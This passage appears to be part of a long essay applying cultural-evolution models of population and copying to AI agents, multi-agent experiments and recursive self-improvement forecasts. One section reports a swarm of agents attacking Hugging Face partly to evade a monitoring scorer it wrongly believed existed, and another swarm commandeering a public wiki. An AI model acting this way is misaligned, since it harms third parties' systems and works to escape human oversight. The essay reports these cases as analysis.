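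*Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, the 2024 review of such experiments, concludes that accumulation is more likely in larger groups, or in groups whose members are only partly connected. That summary is fair if learners can tell whom to copy. None of the experimental groups had more than 16 members, while Henrich's critical populations are in the hundreds or thousands, so the experiments can show that the mechanism exists but not at what group size it stops working. *A cultural evolutionary theory that explains both gradual and punctuated change* (2022) argues that the mechanism may weaken in large societies, because the number of similar options grows with the population, learners find it hard to see which ones work best, and copying whatever has recently succeeded may stop being useful.

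### Why some separation helps

Suppose people are looking for a medicine, and the best one combines an advanced extract of a root with an advanced extract of a bark. Early on, the root works a little better. If everyone can see everyone else's results, they all switch to the root, and nobody develops the bark or finds the combination. If the same people live in two villages, one village may continue with the bark long enough to make a good extract. When a traveller carries one village's extract to the other, somebody can combine the two.

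In 2016, Derex and Boyd compared fully and partly connected groups of the same size on a computer task in which good solutions could come from different starting points. Members of the fully connected groups copied whoever was successful and soon had few different solutions left. The partly connected groups kept more variety and found complex solutions that the fully connected groups did not reach.

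This reverses a simple reading of Henrich's model, in which having more people to copy from is always better. Henrich treats skill as a single quantity, so the most skilled person is the right one to copy. In a task with several lines of development, the person who is ahead today may be following one that leads to a dead end.

Hunter-gatherers seem to live in roughly the partly connected arrangement, in small camps that exchange members and occasionally meet. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* (2022) describes the BaYaka of central Africa, who use 32 of the medicinal plants in one study. Gorillas use nine of them and chimpanzees six. No single BaYaka knew all 32. Henrich and Muthukrishna call such a network a collective brain, because what a society can invent and remember depends on how many minds it connects and how well. For example, a BaYaka camp that lost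 touch with the others would lose the use of any plants that none of its members knew.

Too little contact is also bad, because nobody can combine a root and a bark that are known only to separate groups. According to the review, an intermediate level of contact can be best in network models, but the right level depends on the problem. Dense contact helps when people need to get very good at a few things. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* (2019) finds in simulations that well-connected groups become more proficient but have fewer different skills, and that proficiency rises suddenly once each person learns from about five others on average. So a gradual increase in contact can produce an abrupt rise in skill even when nobody's underlying abilities have changed. In a later simulation, *Pathways to cultural adaptation* (2023), larger populations became more proficient only when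 conditions were stable. When the value of skills changed often, people kept a broad range of them and population size made no difference.

Contact can also make population size matter much more than it does in Henrich's model. *Greater than the sum of its parts?* (2017) models separate populations that invent things on their own and migrants who bring those inventions together, leading to further inventions. In this model, the number of cultural traits grows as the second to fourth power of population size, so doubling the population multiplies the number of traits by four to 16. Some combinations also allow the land to support more people, which further increases the number of traits.

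### A logarithm or something faster

Henrich's model and the contact model differ greatly on how much population matters, partly because Henrich's gives the speed at which people get better at one skill, while the contact model gives the number of skills a population ends up with. Tool counts can be compared directly only with the contact model, and they fit it badly. If the number of kinds of tool rose with even the square of population, Hawaii should have had 62,500 times as many as Malekula. It actually had five and a half times as many, or about 24 per cent more for each doubling of population. Two islands and one class of tools are weak evidence for an exponent, and there is a limit to how many kinds of fish trap are useful. But the comparison does suggest steeply diminishing returns to population among such societies.

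In Henrich's model, the rate at which a skill improves rises only with the logarithm of population size, so each added person contributes less than the one before. Kremer assumes instead that doubling the population doubles the growth rate of technology. The two could agree only if larger populations worked on more skills at once. Inventors spread across many crafts may keep adding new ones, even though adding more people to any single craft brings smaller and smaller gains.

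The formula also leaves the unit of skill undefined. If *z* is the number of fish a net catches, a gain of one unit per generation adds one fish to the catch. If *z* is the natural logarithm of that number, the same gain multiplies the catch by 2.7 each generation. The percentage growth rate then depends on the logarithm of population, and even a slowly rising rate compounds into a large gain over many generations. Henrich wanted to know only whether Tasmanians' skills would improve or decline, and the model is much more reliable for that than for predicting the speed of progress.

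Judging by the evidence from islands and laboratories, population size probably has a real effect on small, isolated groups and a much weaker one on large, connected groups, which are already far above the critical size for most skills. The strength of the effect also depends on people learning independently. Ten thousand people who all draw the same conclusion from the same demonstration count as one person in the term ln *N*. It may be hard to get independent learning from copies of a single AI model.

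## What counts as population when the learners are AI systems

In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any given time on the most-used internal research platform at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models (Raj, *AI is now building AI*, September 2026). *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reports that in the same month, interactive agents worked six hours for every hour that employees worked.

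In Henrich's model, 30,000 people would be more than enough to keep the spear and the fishing net from the earlier example, which need about 620 and 4,550 learners. But the people in the model learn separately and get different results. If the agents all do much the same thing, they may be equivalent to no more than a handful of people.

### Copies, speed, models and computing power

A forecaster could measure the AI population by counting running copies. A developer can start thousands of copies in minutes, so this count can grow faster than any human population, but two copies with the same instructions are nearly the same learner. Counting distinct models avoids that problem and gives a far smaller number, though it ignores anything that copies of one model learn from different tasks.

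Running AI agents faster can increase their yearly gain much more than running more of them, as long as their work does not have to wait for something slow, such as a drug trial. In Henrich's formula, the gain per generation depends on the logarithm of population, while the gain per year also depends on how many generations fit into a year. A million spear-makers improve by 7.4 units per generation and ten million by 9.7. If the million instead went through ten generations in the time of one, they would improve by 74.

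Computing power limits all of these, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips has to choose between more agents, faster agents and agents that work longer on each problem. The limit was looser for human populations, since in Kremer's model better technology fed more inventors. Cooperation also uses computing power. According to Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems*, several agents typically use three to ten times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) as one agent on an equivalent task, because they duplicate background information, send each other messages and summarise results. The computing power needed for 1,000 tasks by single agents would therefore be enough for only 100 to 330 by teams.

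Human attention may be a further limit, because somebody has to decide which results to keep. Wilmers and colleagues describe it as the bottleneck on agents' output at Anthropic. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so they build tools to monitor the agents. Where selection depends on human judgment, extra agents may only produce more variants that nobody compares. However, METR, an independent research organisation, saw no evidence of bottlenecks significant enough to prevent further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Both can be true, because a company can waste much of its agents' work and still progress quickly.

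### A million attempts that resemble one another

Suppose a million agents each design a propeller, and a wind tunnel picks out the best. If the designs are independent and their quality is normally distributed, the best one is on average about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean.

If the quality of any two designs has a correlation of 0.9, then 90 per cent of the variance in quality comes from a part that all the designs share, and picking the best design cannot improve that part. Selection can work only on the part that differs between designs, which has a standard deviation of √0.1, or 0.316. The expected gain is 0.316 × 4.86, or about 1.5 standard deviations, and ten independent designers would do just as well.

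If the correlation between attempts is *ρ*, the best of *N* attempts gains √(1 − *ρ*) times what it would gain if they were independent. The table applies this to a million attempts.

| Correlation between attempts | Expected gain of the best (standard deviations) | Independent learners who would do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.4 | 3.8 | about 7,000 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | about 160 |
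| 0.9 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | fewer than 2 |

If the correlation is 0.9, going from a million copies to a billion raises the expected gain from 1.5 to only about 1.9. Keeping a million copies and reducing the correlation to 0.7 raises it to 2.7. At a correlation of 0.9, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would be equivalent to six or seven independent learners if they all worked on one problem. In practice they work on many problems, so they can make progress on far more of them than seven people could, but the calculation still applies to each problem that many of them attempt.

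### How alike the copies are

Copies of one model don't behave identically, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) nevertheless describes agents making strikingly similar choices. In one experiment, 30 agents started at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them gave their working copy of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writers' workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When the experimenters asked a swarm of agents to make something impressive, over half built either a ray tracer (a program that draws images by following rays of light) or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could communicate, those with similar projects ran into similar failures.

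*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) describes simulated prediction markets, which combine participants' bets into one forecast, with 5, 10, 20 or 40 agents running on the same model. Accuracy stayed between 66.0 and 69.6 per cent at every size, no better than that of a single agent. The agents made similar errors, with a correlation of about 0.70 between two agents' errors.

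For judgments pooled in this way, the effective number of agents is *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*), which can never exceed 1/*ρ*. With a *ρ* of 0.70, 40 agents and a million agents are both equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

This ceiling is much lower than the 160 in the table because a market and a wind tunnel use attempts differently. A market averages judgments, which cancels only the errors that agents do not share. A wind tunnel keeps only the best design, so one unusually good attempt is enough. Many copies should therefore help more where somebody can test the results, as with AlphaEvolve's programs, than where agents have to vote on an answer. The comparison is rough, since two agents may often miss the same questions and still produce designs of different quality.

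Other research suggests that the ceiling varies. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) notes that papers disagree on whether ten agents help and have no common scale for comparing their results. It proposes a law with two parameters that a developer can estimate from a small trial. One parameter indicates whether larger teams still add independent evidence. If it is about zero, there is a hard ceiling, and if it is positive, extra agents continue to contribute something.

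### Prompts, models and private information

The easiest way to make agents differ is to give them different instructions. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that agents with varied personas gave less similar answers and succeeded more often than agents with the same persona. Overlap still rose with the number of agents but fell with each kind of diversity added. The researchers measured overlap by the similarity of the agents' outputs, which they call a coarse measure.

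Telling agents how to organize doesn't always help. In another of Anthropic's experiments, swarms had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some prompts told agents which teams to form, and others made one agent the chief executive. Neither made much difference, and all the games were bad. Assigning roles divides the work, but it doesn't necessarily change what the agents know or which mistakes they make.

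Using different models has a clearer effect. In the prediction-market study, the correlation between agents' errors was 0.70 when they ran on the same model and 0.40 when they ran on different ones. Mixing Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen raised the effective number of agents from 1.4 to about 2.3. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* suggests that the remaining correlation comes from knowledge such models have in common. It attributes much of the uniformity to preference optimization, the stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer. If so, developers could make models more diverse by varying how they train them, though the models might then give answers people like less.

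These were small models, and an effective population of 2.3 is still tiny. But the same fall in correlation, from 0.70 to 0.40, matters much more when a test picks the best attempt. It makes a million attempts equivalent to about 7,000 independent learners instead of 160.

Agents can also differ because they have seen different things. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, since they will have different backgrounds and will not all be Claude models, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people in the same situation. But a group can fail to use the varied information its members hold. In one experiment, four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts they all had favoured the wrong option, while each agent also had some facts of its own that favoured the right one. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly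 about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for groups running on the other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right.

### More agents and different connections

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) varied group size while controlling what each agent knew. Each agent saw a small piece of a national flag and had to name the country. In one arrangement, agents talked in pairs, with one sending a message and the other receiving it, and each could remember only eight messages.

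With agents running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, accuracy was highest in groups of 16 and lower in larger ones. Small groups were more likely to settle on the same wrong country, while large groups more often split between the right country and a plausible alternative. In an example with the French flag, a group of four had too little decisive evidence, a group of 16 agreed on France, and a group of 64 split between France and Peru, whose flags both have vertical bands of red and white.

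The best way to connect agents depended on the model. Groups of GPT-4o agents beat groups of GPT-5.4 agents when they talked in pairs, but lost to them when all answers were public. Mixed teams did best, apparently because the two models made different kinds of mistakes. When a manager that had seen no part of the flag decided from eight agents' reports, GPT-5.4 managers were right 57 per cent of the time and GPT-4o managers about 48 per cent. When all answers were public, better instructions on how to use them raised accuracy from 54 to 81 per cent. Pavlova and Tanaka warn against drawing conclusions about real swarms from such a simple game, but their results rule out any general rule that more agents are better.

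The type of task also matters. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Running on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, whereas agents that each searched an assigned area without cooperating found 21 using 6.5 million. The cooperating agents found about three times as many flaws per token, but roughly half of their flaws lay outside the assigned areas, and inside those areas the two methods were about equally efficient. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods. The same model therefore searched different places when it was organised differently, which is some evidence that organisation can supply variety.

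Agents can search for flaws without depending on one another's work, but they can't build a large program that way. In the fantasy-game experiment, agents merged a smaller proportion of their proposed changes into the shared program as the swarms grew from 10 to 80 agents. The proportion fell most steeply for the older models, whose changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflict mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 both shared much of its code and merged most of its changes. Agents that work separately behave more like several isolated populations than like one large one.

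Another difficulty arises when agents work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) simulated situations in which people shared a resource, such as a computing budget or the money for a group meal. In all four test environments, the group did worse when each person had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Teams sometimes stalled as they grew. Choosing a leader and stating priorities clearly helped agents that shared a budget. Preventing agents from ordering before they had read their messages helped with group meals.

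Some of these failures may be temporary. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that developers would stop relying on elaborate prompts and train agents for teamwork, and Sonnet 5's improvement over Sonnet 4.6 at merging code fits that prediction. But such training could improve cooperation without making agents more varied, and could make them more alike if every developer rewarded the same way of working.

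### What spreads in large communities of agents

Experiments with a few dozen agents give little idea of what thousands would do. Pavlova and Tanaka discuss a 2026 case in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages. A few of them had inferred from a research paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify solutions that did not use the intended weakness in the software. No such check existed, but the belief spread through the agents' message board, and their effort to avoid the imagined monitoring helped motivate the attack. A few agents expressed ethical hesitation, but it rarely affected what they did.

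Another swarm of OpenAI agents turned a public German wiki into a message board and exchanged tactics there in May and June. Agents in large communities evidently learn from one another. But cumulative culture also requires each improvement to lead to another, and fast sharing alone can spread mistakes as easily as discoveries.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of a future with billions of interacting minds, but it doesn't report any skill or body of knowledge that has improved there over time. In the TerraLingua simulation, texts and institutions built on earlier ones only under particular conditions, so having many agents in conversation is probably not enough for culture to accumulate.

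### An intelligence explosion made of many minds

Evans and colleagues, all from a research team at Google, expect the next large increase in intelligence to be "plural, social, and deeply entangled" with people. They do not expect a single mind to improve itself until it surpasses everyone. Their main argument is that earlier "intelligence explosions" came from new ways of combining minds, not from better individual brains. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew. Language let knowledge accumulate without anyone having to reconstruct all of it, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions coordinate over longer periods than any member could. Sumerian grain accounting worked even though the scribes who recorded deliveries did not understand what the accounts did for the whole economy.

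Researchers also see social reasoning inside single models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write out intermediate steps before answering, and in those steps they question and correct themselves from different perspectives. The researchers call this a "society of thought" and found that amplifying the conversation improved accuracy on hard problems. If they are right, the number of running agents is a poor measure of population, because one agent may already contain a small group. In future, an agent could also copy itself to work on parts of a problem, and those copies could make more, until the problem was solved.

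The historical argument is weak on where variety among AI agents would come from. Language and writing connected people who had lived different lives, whereas copies of an agent begin with the same weights and often the same memory. Evans and colleagues recognise that disagreement is needed and propose to create it through institutions with distinct roles, such as judge, attorney and jury, that work regardless of who fills them. But in a court, the judge and the attorney also differ in experience and interests. When Anthropic had agents play a repeated game in which each could cooperate or defect, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards. Institutions may well make better use of differences between agents, but there is little evidence so far that they can create enough of those differences.

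### Henrich on AI

In *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution* (2025), Patel asked Henrich whether AI systems would be far better at cultural learning than people. Henrich thought AI had great potential to expand the collective brain, but he said he had no strong opinions and raised several doubts.

Henrich said a huge number of innovations happened because somebody copied something incorrectly and got a better result. If AI systems copy perfectly, developers will have to reintroduce errors in some other way. He also pointed to the importance of chance meetings, citing research on Silicon Valley that found companies were more likely to cite each other's patents when their employees went to the same coffee shops. He was unsure how developers would deal with running out of training data.

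Henrich also worried that a system of AI agents might be too homogeneous and face too few shocks. Wars, pandemics and bad harvests have forced human societies to try new things and exposed them to new information. Some of the most important inventions were institutions, such as religions with powerful moralizing gods, which may have helped people cooperate. Henrich argues that one branch of Christianity reshaped European families into small monogamous households. He wasn't sure an AI would have thought of this. By his account, no person planned its effects either, and they emerged over centuries from competition between societies.

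Patel replied that AI systems could "meet with everybody at once", and that to them people would look like the isolated Tasmanians. He also suggested that if a company like the early SpaceX consisted of AI systems, its owner could make 1,000 copies, give each a different engineering problem, and do the same with rival teams that worked differently. Henrich found this interesting but pointed out that a successful team might no longer suit the world ten years later. He added that keeping many different versions could solve this problem.

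By this stage both thought that AI could combine exact copying with variety. They differed mainly on how easily the variety would arise, and the experiments with agents built from a single model support Henrich's worry that it may not arise easily.

### When people consult the same AI

AI could also make human learners more alike. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends Henrich's model to study this. In the model, *α* is how far learners typically fall below the person they copy, and *β* is how much their results vary. Zhong and colleagues assume that using AI reduces both. In their main comparison, people who use AI for advice have a 20 per cent lower *α* and a 5 per cent lower *β*, and people who let it do most of the work have 50 per cent lower values of both.

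The spear from the earlier example, with an *α* of 7 and a *β* of 1, shows how the two habits differ:

| | No AI | AI gives advice | AI does most of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average learner's result, compared with the person copied | −6.4 | −5.1 | −3.2 |
| Group's gain per generation, 1,000 learners | +0.5 | +1.5 | +0.2 |
| Group's gain per generation, 1 million learners | +7.4 | +8.1 | +3.7 |

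Each learner does best by relying heavily on AI, but this slows the group's progress, which depends on exceptional learners who surpass everyone before them. Large populations lose more because they would otherwise have more such learners. In the simulations, groups that relied heavily on AI were ahead at first, but groups that used it for advice overtook them after 18 generations.

When individuals copied the AI habits of whoever had more skill, heavy reliance spread to everyone. Using AI for advice could survive only if people lived in groups with strong boundaries, which let the more inventive groups outcompete the others. The percentages are assumptions, and a different balance between lower error and lower variation would give a different outcome. For example, halving *α* and *β* also halves the rate at which a group too small to keep a skill loses it.

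### The case for perfect copying

Henrich's formula can also support Patel's side of the argument. When an AI system learns a useful skill through training, its developer can copy the weights exactly, so *α* is zero. The change per generation is then *β*(0.577 + ln *N*), which is positive for a group of any size as long as its members differ at all. AI systems would have no critical population and could not lose skills in the way that Henrich thinks the Tasmanians did.

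Exact copying can also make up for a considerable loss of variety. Suppose that a correlation of 0.9 reduces *β* to 0.316 of its human value, as it reduced the spread of the propeller designs. For the spear, 1,000 copies then gain 2.4 units per generation and 1,000 people gain 0.5. With a million learners, the copies gain 4.6 and the people 7.4. The gains are equal at about 16,000 learners for the spear and about 290,000 for the net, which is harder to copy. Above these numbers people gain more per generation, but AI systems could still improve faster per year, since a human generation takes about 20 years and agents may finish a round of attempts in a day.

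The calculation favours AI in two ways. It applies to skills stored in the weights, whereas agents that pass on written notes lose information, as Liu's experiments showed. It also assumes that somebody can recognise the best attempt each time. The formula leaves out a possible drawback of instant sharing as well. If every agent adopts today's best method at once, they may all abandon an alternative that would have led further, as in the example of the root and the bark. Developers could prevent this by keeping some groups of agents apart.

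Results from AI research are encouraging for Patel's view. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment in which nine agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem and shared their findings on a forum. They recovered 97 per cent of a gap in performance, while two human researchers recovered 23 per cent in a week. The agents worked for more than 800 hours in total, about ten times as long as two people working ordinary weeks, and cost roughly $18,000. The comparison does not show how much the sharing contributed, or whether one agent with the same computing power would have done as well.

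METR investigated Anthropic as a whole and estimated that its models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with AI responsible for most of the acceleration, the Indian Express reports. Employees who used the most capable internal model thought that it made them about 12 times as productive. If they are right, the effect on their output is like adding 11 employees for each existing one, yet the pace of progress has only about doubled. The difference is probably due partly to the agents doing similar work and partly to limited computing power and human attention. But the productivity estimate comes from informal polls and interviews about the latest model, while the progress estimate covers a period in which most of the work relied on weaker ones.

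## The growth curves this comparison predicts, set against measured AI progress

The pace of progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in a year. Explosive growth might start this way, but a one-off gain from a better research tool would look the same at first. Culture has grown in several ways, from the long stasis of the handaxe to the population boom of the 20th century, so a forecaster who compares AI with culture has to work out which of these growth curves, if any, applies to AI.

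### When a shared feature implies a shared curve

Cultural evolution and much AI research lie between biological evolution and engineering in where their variants come from and how people select them. Their growth curves need not lie halfway between those of evolution and engineering, because a combination of processes can behave unlike any of them alone. For example, people who both invent and copy can improve their tools for thousands of years, but without copying each generation would start again from nothing, and without invention nothing would change.

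If cultural evolution and AI progress share a feature, that is a reason to expect the same growth curve only if the feature produced the curve. World population growth sped up for most of history and then began to slow after 1968. Inventors in 1970 knew at least as much about what they were doing as inventors in 1900, so the mix of blind and guided variation can't explain the change. Kremer's explanation is that richer people had fewer children, so better technology no longer added enough new inventors to keep growth accelerating. Whether the population curve applies to AI therefore depends on whether AI progress adds to the supply of AI researchers, which can't be inferred from how blind or guided their work is.

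Guidance still speeds up growth by making each attempt more likely to succeed, which raises *k* in the growth equation d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*. It changes *r*, and so the shape of the curve, only if progress keeps improving the guidance, as when a stronger model proposes better edits to the code that trains its successor.

### Three conditional predictions

Kremer's link between technology and the number of inventors has a close counterpart in AI. When developers reduce the compute a system needs, the same chips can run more copies of it, and those copies can do more research. If the extra copies raise the effective number of researchers enough, growth should be faster than exponential for as long as the link holds.

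A sudden rise could come from crossing a threshold in how reliably lessons are copied. Developers already copy weights exactly, so the threshold matters mainly for what agents learn in use, the only place where something like Pope's one-time bottleneck may remain. In Liu's experiment, a correct rule survived 89 per cent of handovers. If each lesson also led to 0.05 new ones, as in the earlier arithmetic, the stock of lessons would shrink. With 99 per cent survival, it would double in about 18 handovers. That would take about 350 years for people handing lessons down once a generation, but less than three weeks for agents handing them over once a day. Liu's agents show no sign of crossing such a threshold, though in a game with only a handful of rules, one discovery has little chance of leading to another.

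The comparison with cultural evolution also suggests a slowdown. An apprentice improves quickly while she is learning what her master knows, and then has to find things out for herself. Suppose the target in Boyd and Richerson's formula for guided variation is everything people have written down, and each new AI system closes half the remaining gap. Successive systems will then have learned 50, 75, 87.5 and 94 per cent of it, and the gains shrink from 50 percentage points to about 6. Once little is left to learn, AI knowledge can grow only as fast as people or AI systems add to the record, so the slowdown would end if AI systems began adding a lot themselves.

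These predictions can all be right at different times. A system could catch up quickly, slow down near the limit of recorded knowledge, and speed up again once it was adding enough new knowledge of its own.

### Jones's equation with AI labour

Jones's equation makes the first prediction more exact. It gives the speed of progress as *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*), where *λ* reflects duplication among researchers and *β* the rising difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose that AI systems do all the research. Let *C* be the computing power they run on, and let *A* be their efficiency, the amount of research that one unit of computing power yields. Then:

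1. AI labour is *L* = *C* × *A*.
2. Putting this into Jones's equation gives d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*).
3. If *C* stays fixed, the equation has the general form *k* × *A*^*r*, with *r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

Growth is faster than exponential if *λ* is greater than *β*, meaning that the extra labour more than makes up for the rising difficulty. Each doubling of *A* then takes 2^(1−*r*) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that *λ* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a year.

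| *β* | *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Sixth doubling | Eleventh doubling | Time for the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 6 months | 3 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.7 | 1.0 | the same | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 24 months | 48 months | 20 years |

The first doubling is the same in every row, so the early part of the curve is a poor guide to the rest. The outcome also depends heavily on how much copies of one model duplicate each other's work. If their attempts are so similar that *λ* is only 0.4, a *β* of 0.5 gives an *r* of 0.9, and progress slows down.

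Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still matter a great deal when developers keep adding chips. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.9, efficiency would eventually grow 3.5 times as fast as computing power, so if chips grew by 10 per cent a year, efficiency would grow by 35 per cent. If the number of human researchers grew by 10 per cent a year instead, they would improve efficiency by only about 8 per cent a year. A company's progress could therefore speed up several times over even if its AI systems would make slower and slower progress on a fixed stock of chips.

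However, *A* measures how efficiently a system works, not how intelligent it is. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

### Generation time

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, with every small gain immediately speeding up the next. In practice, developers must train an AI system before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

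With *r* at 2, *k* at 1 and a starting level of 1, *A* reaches infinity after one year in the smooth version of the equation. If each year's gain, still equal to *A*², instead arrives all at once at the end of the year, the level goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million after five years. This eventually outruns every exponential, but *A* is finite at every date because it has grown by a finite number of finite steps.

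A vertical asymptote, the date at which a curve goes to infinity, therefore requires infinitely many turns of the loop in a finite time. Ord illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on computers whose speed they are trying to double. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the researchers now think twice as fast, the next takes six months, and infinitely many fit into four years. If the later doublings instead took a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the time of the first, the total time would grow without limit and there would be no asymptote, however large the gains.

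Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall to zero. If training and testing a new system always takes at least three months, Solomonoff's doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and every later one takes 3. Capability then grows 16-fold a year, which is very fast but still exponential. Ord therefore expects growth to speed up from a human-speed exponential to a machine-speed one, and capability eventually to level off at some limit. The length of an improvement loop also varies widely. An agent can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, pretraining a new model takes months, and a new kind of chip-making machine takes decades. He doubts that the quickest loops can go far alone, since each improves only a small part of the system.

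Human population growth had a similar limit, because a child takes about 20 years to become an inventor.

Henrich's model of skill also leads to growth of the kind Ord describes. If the percentage growth rate rises only with the logarithm of population, and the AI population is proportional to *A*, then d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A* × ln *A*. The logarithm of *A* then grows exponentially, so *A* eventually overtakes any exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time. Ord derives the same equation for researchers who each benefit slightly from having more colleagues. In smooth equations this is a narrow case, because a little extra duplication could make growth no faster than exponential. When gains arrive in steps, however, it is the normal form of faster-than-exponential growth.

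None of this makes fast growth safe or manageable. Ord points out that if AI sped up research tenfold without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

### More researchers or better ones

Replacing *L* with *C* × *A* also assumes that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026) rejects this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that it implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

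His model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work a unit of computing power does on those tasks. He shows that with a fixed stock of chips, progress keeps accelerating only if both improve fast enough.

Suppose a project takes ten days and AI can do nine days' worth of it. If the steps have to happen in fixed proportions, even instant AI work speeds the project up only tenfold, because a person still needs a day for the rest. The tasks that only people can do therefore limit what efficiency alone can achieve. Capability alone isn't enough either, because if AI learned to do more tasks but still needed as much compute to run, the same chips would support the same number of AI researchers, who would have to spread themselves over more work while ideas got harder to find.

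Tadepalli then estimates how many times each kind of progress doubled for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Both numbers have to exceed one. His baseline estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95 per cent range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). The efficiency figure corresponds to *λ*/*β* in Jones's equation, which is 1.4 in the accelerating row of the table above and 0.78 in the slowing one. Both values lie well inside his range, so the best available estimate is consistent with both curves.

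When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 per cent of draws, and uncertainty about its growth rate mattered more than everything else combined. The four estimates of that rate he pools range from about 1.1-fold a year, counting only improvements that don't depend on the size of the model, to 3.2-fold, based on the falling cost of reaching a fixed score on graduate-level science questions.

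The capability estimate rests on more assumptions. Tadepalli combines the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete with an assumed distribution of task lengths in research, so that each doubling of task length automates about 60 per cent of the work people still do. The model leaves out the chips that researchers need for experiments, which could slow progress, and any superhuman judgment about what to research, which could speed it up. It also treats progress as smooth, so its explosions reach infinity in finite time. Ord's lower limit on generation time would turn them into very fast exponentials.

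*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham, Parker Whitfill and seven other economists, also separates efficiency from capability. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) means that better AI systems help to build still better ones. In a note for METR (2026) summarising the work, Cunningham and Whitfill explain that people use the term for anything from slight feedback to full autonomy, so the paper's question is whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". They consider several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including shortages of data or computing power, and AI skills that prove useful only for research. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of these, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. But they call their own estimates very loose, and they are least certain how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery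 of better algorithms.

### Evidence from inside the companies

The most direct evidence of acceleration comes from METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The 95 per cent interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It attributed about 80 per cent of the present acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

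METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to check, and that progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025, which would make later progress look fast. Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

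The estimate also depends on whether unreleased models are included. Anthropic's report on its Haiku 5.5 model gave an acceleration of 1.7, which rose to 1.9 when METR added newer internal models. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the report shows that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. But he grants that someone who saw only public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

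Naam's sceptical response to such forecasts, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration in the public record to catching up with its rivals. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. This fits OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, which reports that the company's median researcher used 2,400 dollars' worth of AI a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September.

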